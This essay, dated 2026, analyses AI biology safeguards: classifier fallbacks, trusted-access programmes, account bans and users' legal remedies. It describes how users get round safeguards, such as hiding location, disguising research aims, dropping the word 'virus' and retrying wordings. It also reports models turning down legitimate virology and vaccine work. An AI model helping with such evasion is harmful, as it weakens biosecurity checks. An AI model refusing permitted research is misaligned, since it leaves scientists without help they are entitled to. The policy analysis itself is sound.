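For the August update, staff rewrote the classifier's training rules and described harmless uses in much more detail. Fable 5 now answers far more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and biology lessons, and gives healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback, so Anthropic conceded that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

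The 85% cut in biology fallbacks implies that at most 15% of the fallbacks under the launch rules were for requests Anthropic still considers dual-use or harmful.

In September Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the same improvement more narrowly, as 85% fewer blocks on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. If that description is accurate, a doctoral student who asks harmless but more advanced questions about biology may have noticed little change.

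Neither announcement included the share of dangerous requests that the new classifier misses. Anthropic wrote only that it had verified that the classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Without the miss rate, nobody outside the company can tell how good the update was, because any developer can cut false positives by letting more dangerous requests through. Anthropic has a plausible reason to keep the figure from the public, since an attacker could use it to estimate how many attempts to make, but that reason doesn't justify keeping it from an independent examiner.

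Anthropic also counts mistakes in a way that favours the classifier. It defines a false positive as a block on something outside the scope of the rules, and professional virology is within that scope. When the classifier blocks a real vaccine developer's request to Fable 5, it is working as designed, and Anthropic does not count an error.

The tasks that remain blocked include some that the models are most useful for. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards, to design binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body. Finding a good binder is the first step towards many drugs. Two outside organisations tested designs for 12 targets, and nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the 10–15% typical in the field. One target was a protein from the Nipah virus, which kills many of the people it infects. A Nipah researcher who gave the same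 task to Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, would get an answer from an Opus model instead.

### What happens to a million requests

Even an accurate classifier stops mostly innocent people if malicious requests are rare. Suppose users send 1,000,000 biology requests, of which 100 are malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These figures are illustrative.

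| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 999,900 |
| Blocked | 95 | 9,999 |
| Answered | 5 | 989,901 |

The share of blocked requests that are malicious is:

95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

So more than 99% of blocked requests are harmless. If Anthropic cut wrongly blocked requests by 85% and the classifier still caught 95 malicious ones, it would block about 1,500 harmless requests, which would still be 94% of all blocked requests.

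The classifier can still be a good one. It lets through 99% of harmless requests, most of the people it blocks only get one somewhat worse answer, and any one of the 95 malicious requests might have contributed to an epidemic. But the calculation shows that a flag is very weak evidence against the person who triggered it. A company can reasonably send that person to a weaker model because of a flag, but it would need much more evidence to close their account.

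The 95% figure is also less reassuring because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 14 wordings of a request would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. But building a weapon would require many answers, and the classifier has another chance to catch the attacker with each request. Companies therefore also look for patterns across an account's requests.

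Identity checks improve these results considerably. Professional scientists ask far more borderline questions than other people, so suppose they sent 8,000 of the 9,999 wrongly blocked requests. A trusted access programme verifies all these scientists and stops blocking their requests. Suppose also that five of the 100 malicious requests come from people who pass the checks. The classifier screens the other 95 and misses about five, so about ten malicious requests get an answer, twice as many as before. The number of harmless requests blocked falls from about 10,000 to about 2,000.

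Whether that is a good exchange depends on who the five are. A trained virologist with a laboratory could do much more with an answer than an anonymous novice. But the company would know her name and employer, which may deter her and would help investigators afterwards.

Checks cannot reveal what a person intends, and sometimes the person's employer is the danger. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by the US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The scientists in such programmes have real degrees and work at real institutes. Checks also do not help harmless users who cannot pass them, such as a retired researcher or a student whose university has not applied.

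### How much the models help an attacker

All of this matters only if the answers would help a malicious person. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of its models, argues that lack of know-how has become a more important obstacle as other obstacles have shrunk. Synthetic DNA costs less than it did, suppliers sell standard reagent kits, and basic laboratory equipment is easy to buy. A model that supplies the missing know-how could therefore make a bigger difference now than when materials were hard to get.

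However, the best-designed public evidence is a randomised trial in which help from AI models made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of biology tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the trial, which had 153 participants working in a real laboratory. Studies of written plans can't show whether AI models help novices do laboratory work, because a novice with perfect instructions may still contaminate the cells.

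But the trial used models from the middle of 2025, about a year older than Fable 5, and the newer models are much more capable. A trial of 153 people can also miss a modest benefit. And it studied novices, whereas a model that matches experts may be most useful to someone who is already skilled at lab work but lacks a particular specialist's knowledge. The trial is a good reason to doubt alarming claims about the models of 2025, but it can't show that Fable 5 is safe.

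Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could match human specialists, using expert red-teamers, automated tests and an exercise that paired PhD-level biologists with AI experts. It concluded that the model was more capable than Mythos 5 but fell short of the next risk tier in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and it kept the same safeguards.

Outsiders have trouble checking such conclusions. The anonymous biologist pointed out that readers of the Fable 5 system card could not see the inputs, the setup or the model's answers for tests such as "DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion". The biologist also doubted that a multiple-choice virology exam measures danger at all. Unable to inspect the risk tests, the biologist spent about an hour on BioMysteryBench, an Anthropic biology benchmark that people can apply to see, and reported several mistakes. One question asked which human organ some data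 came from, but the genes were from a mouse. In another, the sample that was supposed to be contaminated with a bacterium matched a fungus.

These mistakes are embarrassing, but they are weak evidence that Anthropic exaggerates the danger. A wrong answer key usually lowers a model's score, because the model loses marks for correct answers. BioMysteryBench also measures data analysis, not the ability to help with weapons. Anthropic has a good reason to keep some tests private, since a detailed test of how to evade DNA-order screening would help anyone trying to evade it. The complaint is more convincing as an argument for giving outside reviewers confidential access.

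The post also argues that slow experiments, not a lack of intelligence, hold biology back, so AI will bring gradual progress and no sudden leap in danger. That is probably right about new drugs, which have to go through years of trials. It is less reassuring about weapons, because someone who wanted to produce a known pathogen would need to carry out existing methods, not discover new ones.

Scientists disagree about how much to restrict. An international group of more than 100 scientists has called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train models, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

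### One vaccine question and three models

Lassa fever is endemic in Nigeria, and after a resurgence the federal government asked researchers to develop vaccines. One of them, whose laboratory works with viruses that infect bacteria, wanted to design a vaccine from the genetic sequences of the strains circulating in the country, and asked ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek for guidance. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their help. DeepSeek helped design the viral protein fragments for the vaccine, which the researcher then prepared to test in the laboratory.

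This is a single case, and different wording might have produced different answers. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek's help was good, because the researcher had not yet tested the design. Still, the case is an example of the most permissive company determining what help people can get. The two refusals sent a vaccine researcher to a competitor with looser rules, and they prevented nothing even if the request was dangerous. They would have made more sense if ChatGPT or Claude could have given much better help than DeepSeek, because an attacker would then also have lost useful help.

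The case also shows that such rules are likely to burden people who study dangerous viruses, since they run into the restrictions most often. American and European companies write the rules out of concern about epidemics, while many of the people studying these viruses work in places where the viruses already kill people.

### Who can get the biology models

OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, its model for the life sciences, in April 2026. It first offered the model only to vetted business customers in the United States, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. Early users included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna and the Allen Institute, a research organisation. Eligible organisations in other countries did not get access until September.

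Besides the rules on misconduct and insider threats described earlier, OpenAI's *Request access* requires an applicant to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, limit the model to people with an approved need for it and have "enterprise-grade" security. The person who submits the form must pass a government ID check. OpenAI reviews the applications and decides whether to approve them.

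OpenAI now has two tiers of access. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments, with stricter monitoring. Research is for work at the frontier of biology and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which OpenAI offers to a limited set of organisations. An organisation with Discovery access needs another review to get Research access. The tiers are a sensible way to give more laboratories some access without giving everyone the most dangerous capabilities.

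The criteria suit a large drug company, which already has a compliance department. A start-up with three employees may do equally careful work without a formal process for reporting misconduct or a programme against insider threats. OpenAI has good reason to ask for these, because a laboratory with poor security could have its account stolen. But the requirements measure an organisation's administration at least as much as the danger of its research.

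University scientists face further obstacles. Applicants must have the authority to represent their organisation, so a junior researcher cannot apply for herself, and approval for one laboratory does not extend to the rest of the university. OpenAI's plan for academic laboratories covers only US universities, so the laboratory in Nigeria would have to apply as an organisation with a business agreement and meet the same security standard as Moderna.

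OpenAI also runs programs that loosen the safeguards on its general models. One of them, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is for select institutions with service agreements. In describing it, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program has a similar aim but involves the US government. It gives professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards designed for biology research and development, while keeping their other safeguards. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in August, in partnership with the government. In September it limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations and said it was coordinating with the government to admit foreign ones. By December, life scientists could apply to use Mythos 5.2.

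The government's involvement could make the programme more legitimate, because officials know more about foreign weapons programmes and answer to voters. But Anthropic did not explain in its announcements who makes the final decision on an application or whether officials can veto one. A foreign biologist who gets no answer can't tell whether the company or the US government is responsible. The government also has less reason than a health agency to care whether a laboratory in Lagos or Dhaka can develop a vaccine.

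The same August, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted places on Claude to scientists around the world. The head of any academic or non-profit laboratory could apply, but those in biology and chemistry would get only the Opus models for their research, a limit that did not apply to physicists with the same kind of account.

Some of them would benefit more from looser safeguards than from a better model. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a test of designing binders from scratch, and that Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. A drug designer using Opus 5.5 without safeguards would do almost as well on this task as with Mythos 5.2, so the company could help many more laboratories without sharing its most capable model. But Opus 5.5 without safeguards would presumably also help an attacker with the same task almost as much as Mythos 5.2 would.

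### The scientists Anthropic banned

In September Anthropic reported that it had blocked multiple accounts for using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It had identified about 35 "distinct research efforts" of potential concern over 30 days of activity. It described five cases in detail. Scripps News reported that the people in these cases were working scientists and that Anthropic did not name their institutions or countries.

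One of them had asked for help with a grant application to study how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades the immune system. The proposed work was gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Another, outside the United States, was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals and causes severe illness. Other cases involved venom toxins and the family of viruses that includes smallpox and mpox.

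Anthropic admitted that it could not be certain whether these scientists meant harm. Research on all these subjects has legitimate uses. Public health agencies need to know how bird flu might adapt to people, and captopril, the company's own example of beneficial research, came from venom. The grant application is slight evidence that the scientist meant no harm, since someone with a secret plan would not usually describe it to a funding body. The work could still be dangerous, because a government can fund a weapons programme through grants, and even well-meant gain-of-function research can cause an accident.

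The stronger evidence against the scientists was that, according to Anthropic, they had bypassed its regional restrictions on Claude and disguised the purpose of their research to avoid its safeguards. Users who hide what they are doing give a company good reason to stop serving them. Anthropic can close an account that breaks its rules without proving that the user is building a weapon.

Evasion is much weaker evidence of malice, though, because many users without malicious aims would do it too. A scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to evade the regional controls to use Claude at all, whatever she is working on. Someone who has had a dozen harmless questions blocked may get impatient and learn to leave out the word "virus".

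If, for illustration, Anthropic kept finding 35 such efforts every 30 days and one in 100 was malicious, it would find about 425 a year, about four of them malicious. Stopping those four could easily justify closing all the accounts, but the closures would also put more than 400 legitimate research efforts under suspicion of contributing to biological weapons.

Anthropic judged these cases from what it could see of the scientists' use of Claude. Its usage policy let it act on suspicion, with no standard of proof and no outside body to hear the scientists' side. A hearing before a ban would be risky, because it would give a real attacker time to save Claude's answers and open another account. A hearing after the ban would not carry that risk, because the account would stay closed while the scientist showed an approval from her institution's safety committee or explained why she had hidden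 her location.

Anthropic also argued that AI companies increasingly see threats that governments and international bodies cannot. That is a good reason for companies to report the most serious cases to the authorities. A biosafety regulator can ask a scientist's employer whether it approved the work and can inspect the laboratory, whereas Anthropic can only read what people type. But a report to a government can harm the scientist far more than a closed account, especially in a country without independent courts, so there is more reason to hear her side once officials are involved.

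The report met some scepticism, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026). Anthropic kept the scientists anonymous, which protected people who may have done nothing wrong but also meant that their colleagues could not dispute its account.

### Anthropic's own laboratory

While Anthropic was deciding which biologists could use its best models, it was also building its own biology business. It announced its drug programmes in June, and its laboratory was operating by September. It had bought the start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock, according to Business Standard, and appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to its board.

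Anthropic also sells tools to other laboratories. *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now* (Buntz, 2026) describes the launch of Claude Science, which connects Claude to more than 60 scientific databases and other sources. Anthropic therefore supplies drug researchers, may compete with them, and decides which of them may use Mythos.

Anthropic's staff have already used Mythos 5.1 to design binders, the kind of work that many drug programmes start with. A rival laboratory waiting for approval must do the same work with a weaker model or one with tighter safeguards, and each month it waits could help Anthropic.

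Several facts make a commercial motive less likely. Anthropic says its drug work focuses on rare diseases and on early research that traditional firms find financially unattractive, and it is not running clinical trials for now. Drug companies are also potential customers, so Anthropic loses sales whenever it turns one away. The company also does not seem to use the restriction to charge verified scientists more. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, less than the $10 Anthropic charged for Fable 5.1 at launch. The restriction on biology also began with a safety concern the company had written about for years.

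The conflict of interest remains even if everyone at Anthropic acts in good faith. The company could reduce it by limiting its own drug researchers to the models that verified outside laboratories can use, under the same safeguards. Its researchers would then have a reason to complain about bad rules instead of benefiting from them.

The 30-day retention rule, which applies to Mythos 5.2 by default, creates a similar difficulty for confidential data. Few drug companies would normally show unpublished research to a firm with its own drug programme. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which leaves the data with the customer, would largely solve this. Until it is available, the company lets eligible customers in its cybersecurity programme keep their existing zero-retention agreements for Mythos 5.2, but it has not announced the same exception for life scientists.

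## What a blocked user can do as of December 2026

The virologist whose influenza question Fable 5 passed to a weaker model can complain to Anthropic, a public authority or a court, or she can ask another company's model. Her chances depend on where she lives and on whether Anthropic has blocked one request or closed her account. Suppose she works in Portugal, and Anthropic, after flagging many of her questions, wrongly concludes that she is dangerous and bans her.

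### Getting a reason

The blocked user learns of the ban when she logs in. She already knew which questions Anthropic had flagged, because its apps announce each fallback, but not the exact rule behind each flag. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists three grounds for closing an account: repeatedly violating the usage policy, signing up from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, and breaking the terms of service. These grounds are very general, so if Anthropic tells her only that she broke the usage policy, she can't tell which of several hundred conversations she has to defend.

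OpenAI can also deactivate an account for other reasons, including signs that somebody has broken into it or the user's failure to complete an identity check. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company "may notify" a user of its reasons, but it doesn't promise to. In a forum post, *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a software developer in Kazakhstan said that OpenAI closed their API organisation on 30 March 2026 without naming a rule, rejected an appeal in less than a day and refused to consider another.

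This account comes from only one side, and OpenAI may have had a good reason that it didn't disclose. A detailed explanation can show an attacker what to change next time. But a company can usually name the rule and the date of the conversation without explaining how its detection works.

### Appealing to the company

Only someone who has logged in with the banned account can use Anthropic's appeal form. The company's own Safeguards team reviews the appeal, and Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than normal. In the meantime, the virologist can export her conversations, although Anthropic may limit what she gets, depending on the violation. If Anthropic has instead paused her laboratory's organisation because of unusual activity, she can ask for a review of the pause.

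A user blocked by OpenAI can appeal through a link in the notification email or through an online form. OpenAI says only that it "may reassess" the case, but it promises to reverse its action if the appeal succeeds. OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* sets a target of 10 business days for reviewing British users' reports, appeals and complaints.

Google also takes appeals through a form, at least for its programming tool Antigravity. In *Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban*, a user reported discovering a suspension on 22 April 2026 and being told that the account would be restored within 24 to 72 hours. The user said the account was still suspended more than 90 hours later.

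Appeals can correct mistakes. In *Account Deactivated*, on OpenAI's forum, rvarella complained that the company was denying appeals without explanation after a bug had closed people's accounts. A reply confirmed "a known issue" and told users still locked out to open a support ticket, so those whose appeals OpenAI had already rejected had good reason to try again.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's procedures cover warnings, bans and similar penalties. The virologist can't use them to get a ruling on a single fallback, so she can only use the feedback button.

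### What the ban figures show

Anthropic has published half-yearly figures on bans, appeals and reversals since February 2025. The table combines the figures from its February 2025 report with those from its updates of August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, the latest. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
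|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026 about one appeal in nine succeeded. It is tempting to conclude that about one ban in nine was a mistake, but the figures don't show that, because few banned users appeal and those who do may not be typical. Let W be the number of wrongful bans, a the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and r the share of their appeals that the reviewers get right. If the reviewers never restore an account that deserved its ban, then:

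reversals = W × a × r

so W = 42,000 ÷ (a × r)

Anthropic's figures are consistent with very different numbers of wrongful bans. If every wrongly banned user appealed and reviewers made no mistakes, there were 42,000, or 0.4% of all bans. If reviewers made no mistakes but wrongly banned users appealed at the same rate as everyone else, about 3.5%, there were 1.2 million, or 10.6%. If a tenth of wrongly banned users appealed and reviewers overturned four in five of their bans, there were 525,000.

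Wrongly banned users may appeal more often than others because they have a good case, or less often if they don't know they can or find it easier to open an account elsewhere. Somebody who opens thousands of accounts to send spam is unlikely to appeal each ban, and a wave of such accounts could explain much of the rise to 11.4 million. Anthropic doesn't break down the total by reason.

Successful appeals grew about 25-fold between the last two periods, while bans grew about eightfold. This increase is just as hard to interpret, because Anthropic may have made more mistakes or its reviewers may have become better at correcting them. The company could settle the question by having people check a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed, and publishing the result.

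Still, Anthropic publishes more about bans and appeals than OpenAI does. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives worldwide figures for government requests and reports of child abuse, but not for bans or appeals. OpenAI reports on complaints from EU users, as the law requires. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the figures count warnings as suspensions and can count several actions against one piece of content, so they overstate how many people lost access.

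Social media platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed to them, according to the European Commission. That is almost three times the share of appealed decisions that Anthropic reversed in its latest figures. But many of the platforms' decisions concerned single posts, which a reviewer can judge more easily than a person's intentions over months of conversations.

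### What users agree to

The virologist accepted Anthropic's terms before she first used Claude, and those terms largely determine what she can claim now. In November 2025, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues studied the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and DeepSeek from the position of an EU customer (*Terms of (Ab)Use*, 2026). They drew up 59 questions, which two people answered separately for each service, using 21 documents in all. A colleague with experience of legal terms then settled their disagreements.

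The readers disagreed, or one of them missed something, in 86 cases, about a quarter of the answers. They were researchers with a list of questions and examples to guide them, so an ordinary customer would probably misunderstand more.

The terms of the six services did not describe the services' specific features or promise any level of quality. All six let the company change the service without notice, made the user solely responsible for her inputs and the model's outputs, and let the company suspend or end her access for a violation. None specified which violations lead to suspension and which to termination. Claude's terms also let Anthropic degrade the service, without explaining what that means. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI offered some human involvement in decisions on suspension or termination.

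Some companies' terms also affect where a user can complain. DeepSeek's terms applied Chinese law to all users, wherever they lived. Mistral's terms prohibited customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required it.

Pandit and colleagues argue that holding users responsible for outputs is unworkable, because the company controls the model, the hidden instructions that accompany each prompt and the filters, while the user can only reword her question. This is convincing for accidents, such as a harmless question that produces forbidden text, but less so for someone who deliberately tries to get a dangerous answer. The study covered only contract documents, so it leaves out help pages such as Anthropic's instructions for appeals, though these bind a company less than a contract does.

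Researchers have additional problems. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, also as of November 2025. They listed every clause in Anthropic's terms, the longest of the five, compared the other companies' terms with them, and sorted the rules into 15 categories. Anthropic had rules in all 15, OpenAI in 13, Google in 10, DeepSeek in eight and xAI in seven. The categories came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, so those two companies were bound to have rules in many of them.

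Davidson and colleagues' more useful findings concern work that the terms neither clearly allow nor forbid. OpenAI prohibited national security uses without its "review and approval", but the researchers found no link for requesting a review. A psychologist studying how chatbots persuade people might break Anthropic's rule against products that use manipulative or deceptive techniques. A sociologist using a model to detect emotions in social media posts might break another. Davidson and colleagues interviewed no affected researchers, so it isn't clear how many projects these rules have stopped. They propose a standard addendum that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight. It would cover far more fields than the safe harbour for people who test AI systems.

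### A new rule with five weeks' notice

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced that from 12 November it would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (2026) reported that the rule applies only in extreme cases. Users may still get frustrated, write dark fiction and do research.

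Few people will break this rule, and Anthropic announced it 35 days in advance, so a user who objected had time to leave. The rule is a good example of how a company changes its rules, because so much about it is open to dispute. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. Customers who agree with him still have to obey the rule, and Anthropic decides which cruelty is "needless".

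All six services that Pandit and colleagues studied promised 30 days' notice of new terms, after which a user must accept them or leave. That works reasonably well for someone who has just started using a chatbot, but less well for a laboratory that has spent a year building its software around one and would have little time to rebuild it.

### European law: reasons and complaints

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives internet users rights against companies that remove their posts or close their accounts. Legislators wrote it with social media and online shops in mind, so chatbots don't fit neatly into its categories. The table shows the main duties and who owes them.

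| Duty | Who owes it | Does it reach chatbots? |
|---|---|---|
| Give specific reasons for closing an account over content (Article 17) | Hosting services, which store information for users | Arguably, because chatbots store conversations |
| Hear complaints free of charge, and not decide them by software alone (Article 20) | Online platforms, which also make users' information public | Most clearly for public features, such as a catalogue of users' own chatbots |
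| Cooperate with an outside dispute body (Article 21) | Online platforms | As for Article 20 |
| Assess and reduce risks to society, and undergo audits (Articles 34, 35 and 37) | Very large platforms and search engines | ChatGPT's search function, by January 2027 |

Article 17 would require Anthropic to tell the virologist which facts it relied on, which rule it thought she had broken and why, and whether software made the decision. She could then write an appeal that answered the accusation. The duty covers penalties for information that a user provided, which could include her prompts. It probably wouldn't cover a ban for using Claude from an unsupported country.

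The companies interpret the law differently. In its report for 2025, OpenAI covers all of ChatGPT and says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. It was already counting accounts closed over content in its report for 2024. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only "some aspects" of Claude.ai. If private conversations are not among them, the virologist may have weaker rights at Anthropic than at OpenAI for the same conduct.

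On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it searches the web to answer some prompts but not others (Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think it remains open whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function itself. They argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway, as a "related system".

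The designation does little for an individual user who is wrongly blocked. Being designated a search engine doesn't make a service an online platform, so the user gains no new right to complain or go to a dispute body. The designation may help blocked users as a group, because OpenAI will have to assess risks to fundamental rights, including freedom of information. Approved researchers will also be able to request data on these risks. They might use it to measure how often the service refuses harmless questions about medicine, which no user can do from her own account.

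Many social media users already take disputes to outside settlement bodies. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* describes five bodies that have handled tens of thousands of eligible disputes from all 27 EU member states. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, received 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, more than 12,000 of them within its scope, according to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*. In October 2025 the centre covered Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest but no chatbot, according to RTÉ's *Nudity, bullying and hate speech among complaints to social media appeals body*.

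Even if a dispute body took her case, it might not be able to judge it. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) reports that in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, platforms are unable or unwilling to supply the content the centre needs for an independent review. The problem could be worse with a chatbot, because the evidence would be private conversations and the company might consider some of them dangerous to share. The dispute body's decision also wouldn't bind the company.

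She can complain to Portugal's digital services regulator, which can pass the case to its Irish counterpart, since Anthropic provides Claude in the EU through an Irish company. A regulator can investigate whether Anthropic has broken the law and fine it if so, but doesn't normally decide whether one user's questions about influenza were harmless.

### European law: automated decisions and consumer contracts

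The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is more promising for a blocked user because it applies whether or not a chatbot counts as a platform. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, but the user can then give her side, contest the decision and demand that a person reconsider it.

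Pandit and colleagues consider suspension and termination to be legal effects because they change a binding contract. A ban that cuts a scientist off from a tool she needs for work could also count as similarly significant, but a single fallback almost certainly doesn't.

Anthropic doesn't publish how many of its bans involve a human decision, but the number of bans makes it likely that most don't. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of the 11.4 million accounts banned in the first half of 2026, the work would take 950,000 hours, or roughly 1,000 people working full time for six months. At the same speed, the 398,000 appeals would take about 33,000 hours, or about 35 people. Spending half an hour on each appeal would take about 200 people. A company of Anthropic's size can therefore afford to have a person review every appeal properly, even if it can't do so for every ban.

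The GDPR also lets her request the personal data a company holds about her, which probably includes any flags on her account. The company normally has a month to answer. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can get an explanation of the procedure and principles that software actually applied to their data. If a company claims that this would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. Anthropic could claim that details of its classifiers are trade secrets, but a regulator or court would then decide.

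These rights belong to individuals. A laboratory has no personal data of its own, so it can't use them if Anthropic closes its organisational account. A company can also avoid Article 22 by having a person genuinely review each ban before it takes effect.

European consumer law protects people who buy for private purposes, so it would cover a patient asking about her blood test but probably not a virologist using Claude for her job. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if it is contrary to good faith and creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including those that let a seller change a service without a valid reason. Pandit and colleagues found several such terms, which they call "potentially unfair" because only a court or regulator can decide. They considered it clearly unfair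 that DeepSeek's terms apply only Chinese law.

Another directive, on digital content, lets a consumer leave a contract free of charge if the seller changes the service in a way that harms her more than slightly. A subscriber who has paid for a year when a new classifier starts blocking most of her questions might get part of her money back, but the classifier would still block those questions.

### American law

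If the virologist worked in Boston, she would not have most of these rights. She would have to argue that Anthropic had broken its contract with her, but the contract mostly lets the company decide who has access. Courts expect parties to use such discretion in good faith. A ban meant to punish her for criticising Anthropic might fail that test, but one caused by a classifier error probably wouldn't.

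Under OpenAI's *Informal Dispute Resolutions*, a user usually has to start by submitting a form to the company. If they haven't settled within 60 days, either side can begin arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court. Users can opt out of mandatory arbitration. Few will pursue either route over a $20-a-month subscription, and an arbitrator is more likely to award a refund than to make OpenAI answer questions about influenza.

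Consumer law is more useful when a company has misled people. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, and many states let customers sue over them. The limits on AI research that Anthropic hid from paying customers in June would have made a better case than today's visible fallbacks. Companies that announce their restrictions face less risk under these laws, so the laws encourage honesty about restrictions, but they don't require the restrictions to be sensible.

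Civil rights law forbids companies from refusing customers for some reasons, such as race. A virologist has no comparable protection if a company refuses her because of her research subject.

Three states have passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules but a 72-hour reporting deadline, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) called it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers,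 starting in 2028.

These laws are meant to protect the public from dangerous models. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A classifier that lets through instructions for a weapon can lead to such an incident. The definition doesn't cover the harm from wrongly blocking a thousand vaccine researchers, even if the delay to their vaccines eventually causes more deaths.

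SB 53 requires a developer releasing a new frontier model to publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on using it, and to provide a way for people to contact the company. The virologist could check the published restrictions to see whether Anthropic had announced one on virology. But the company doesn't have to justify the restriction to her or respond to her message with a decision, and only the state's attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the publication rules.

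The Illinois audits could bring more outside scrutiny, but auditors who check whether a company follows its safety framework have no particular reason to look for harmless requests that it blocked. The three laws may even encourage excessive caution, because a developer may be investigated and fined for allowing a dangerous request but not for blocking a harmless one. That is a reasonable priority for laws about catastrophes, but it leaves the market to correct unnecessary blocking.

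### Switching to another company

Customers can put pressure on a company by leaving if it wants to keep them and they have somewhere better to go. A blocked user has many alternatives for ordinary work, such as summarising documents or writing simple programs, but far fewer for the work that companies restrict most.

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models on general sale. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2026. That is roughly two in five inhabitants and more than four times the DSA's threshold for designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine cited an earlier figure of 159.1 million. People can use several chatbots, so these numbers measure ChatGPT's reach, not its market share. Still, Vermeulen and Lemoine no longer think it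 far-fetched that the EU might also designate OpenAI under the Digital Markets Act, which covers companies that control access to a market.

Competition between these companies has not produced better terms for blocked users. The six services that Pandit and colleagues studied have much the same terms. The models differ more in what they will answer. The Nigerian vaccine researcher, for example, got help from DeepSeek after ChatGPT and Claude had held back.

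A company may also not mind losing the customers it blocks. A virologist pays the same subscription as someone who asks for recipes, but her questions carry far more risk and cost more to check. If she leaves, Anthropic loses a little revenue but also takes on less risk. The banks that objected to the 30-day retention rule could take large contracts elsewhere, which gave Anthropic a much stronger reason to change its terms.

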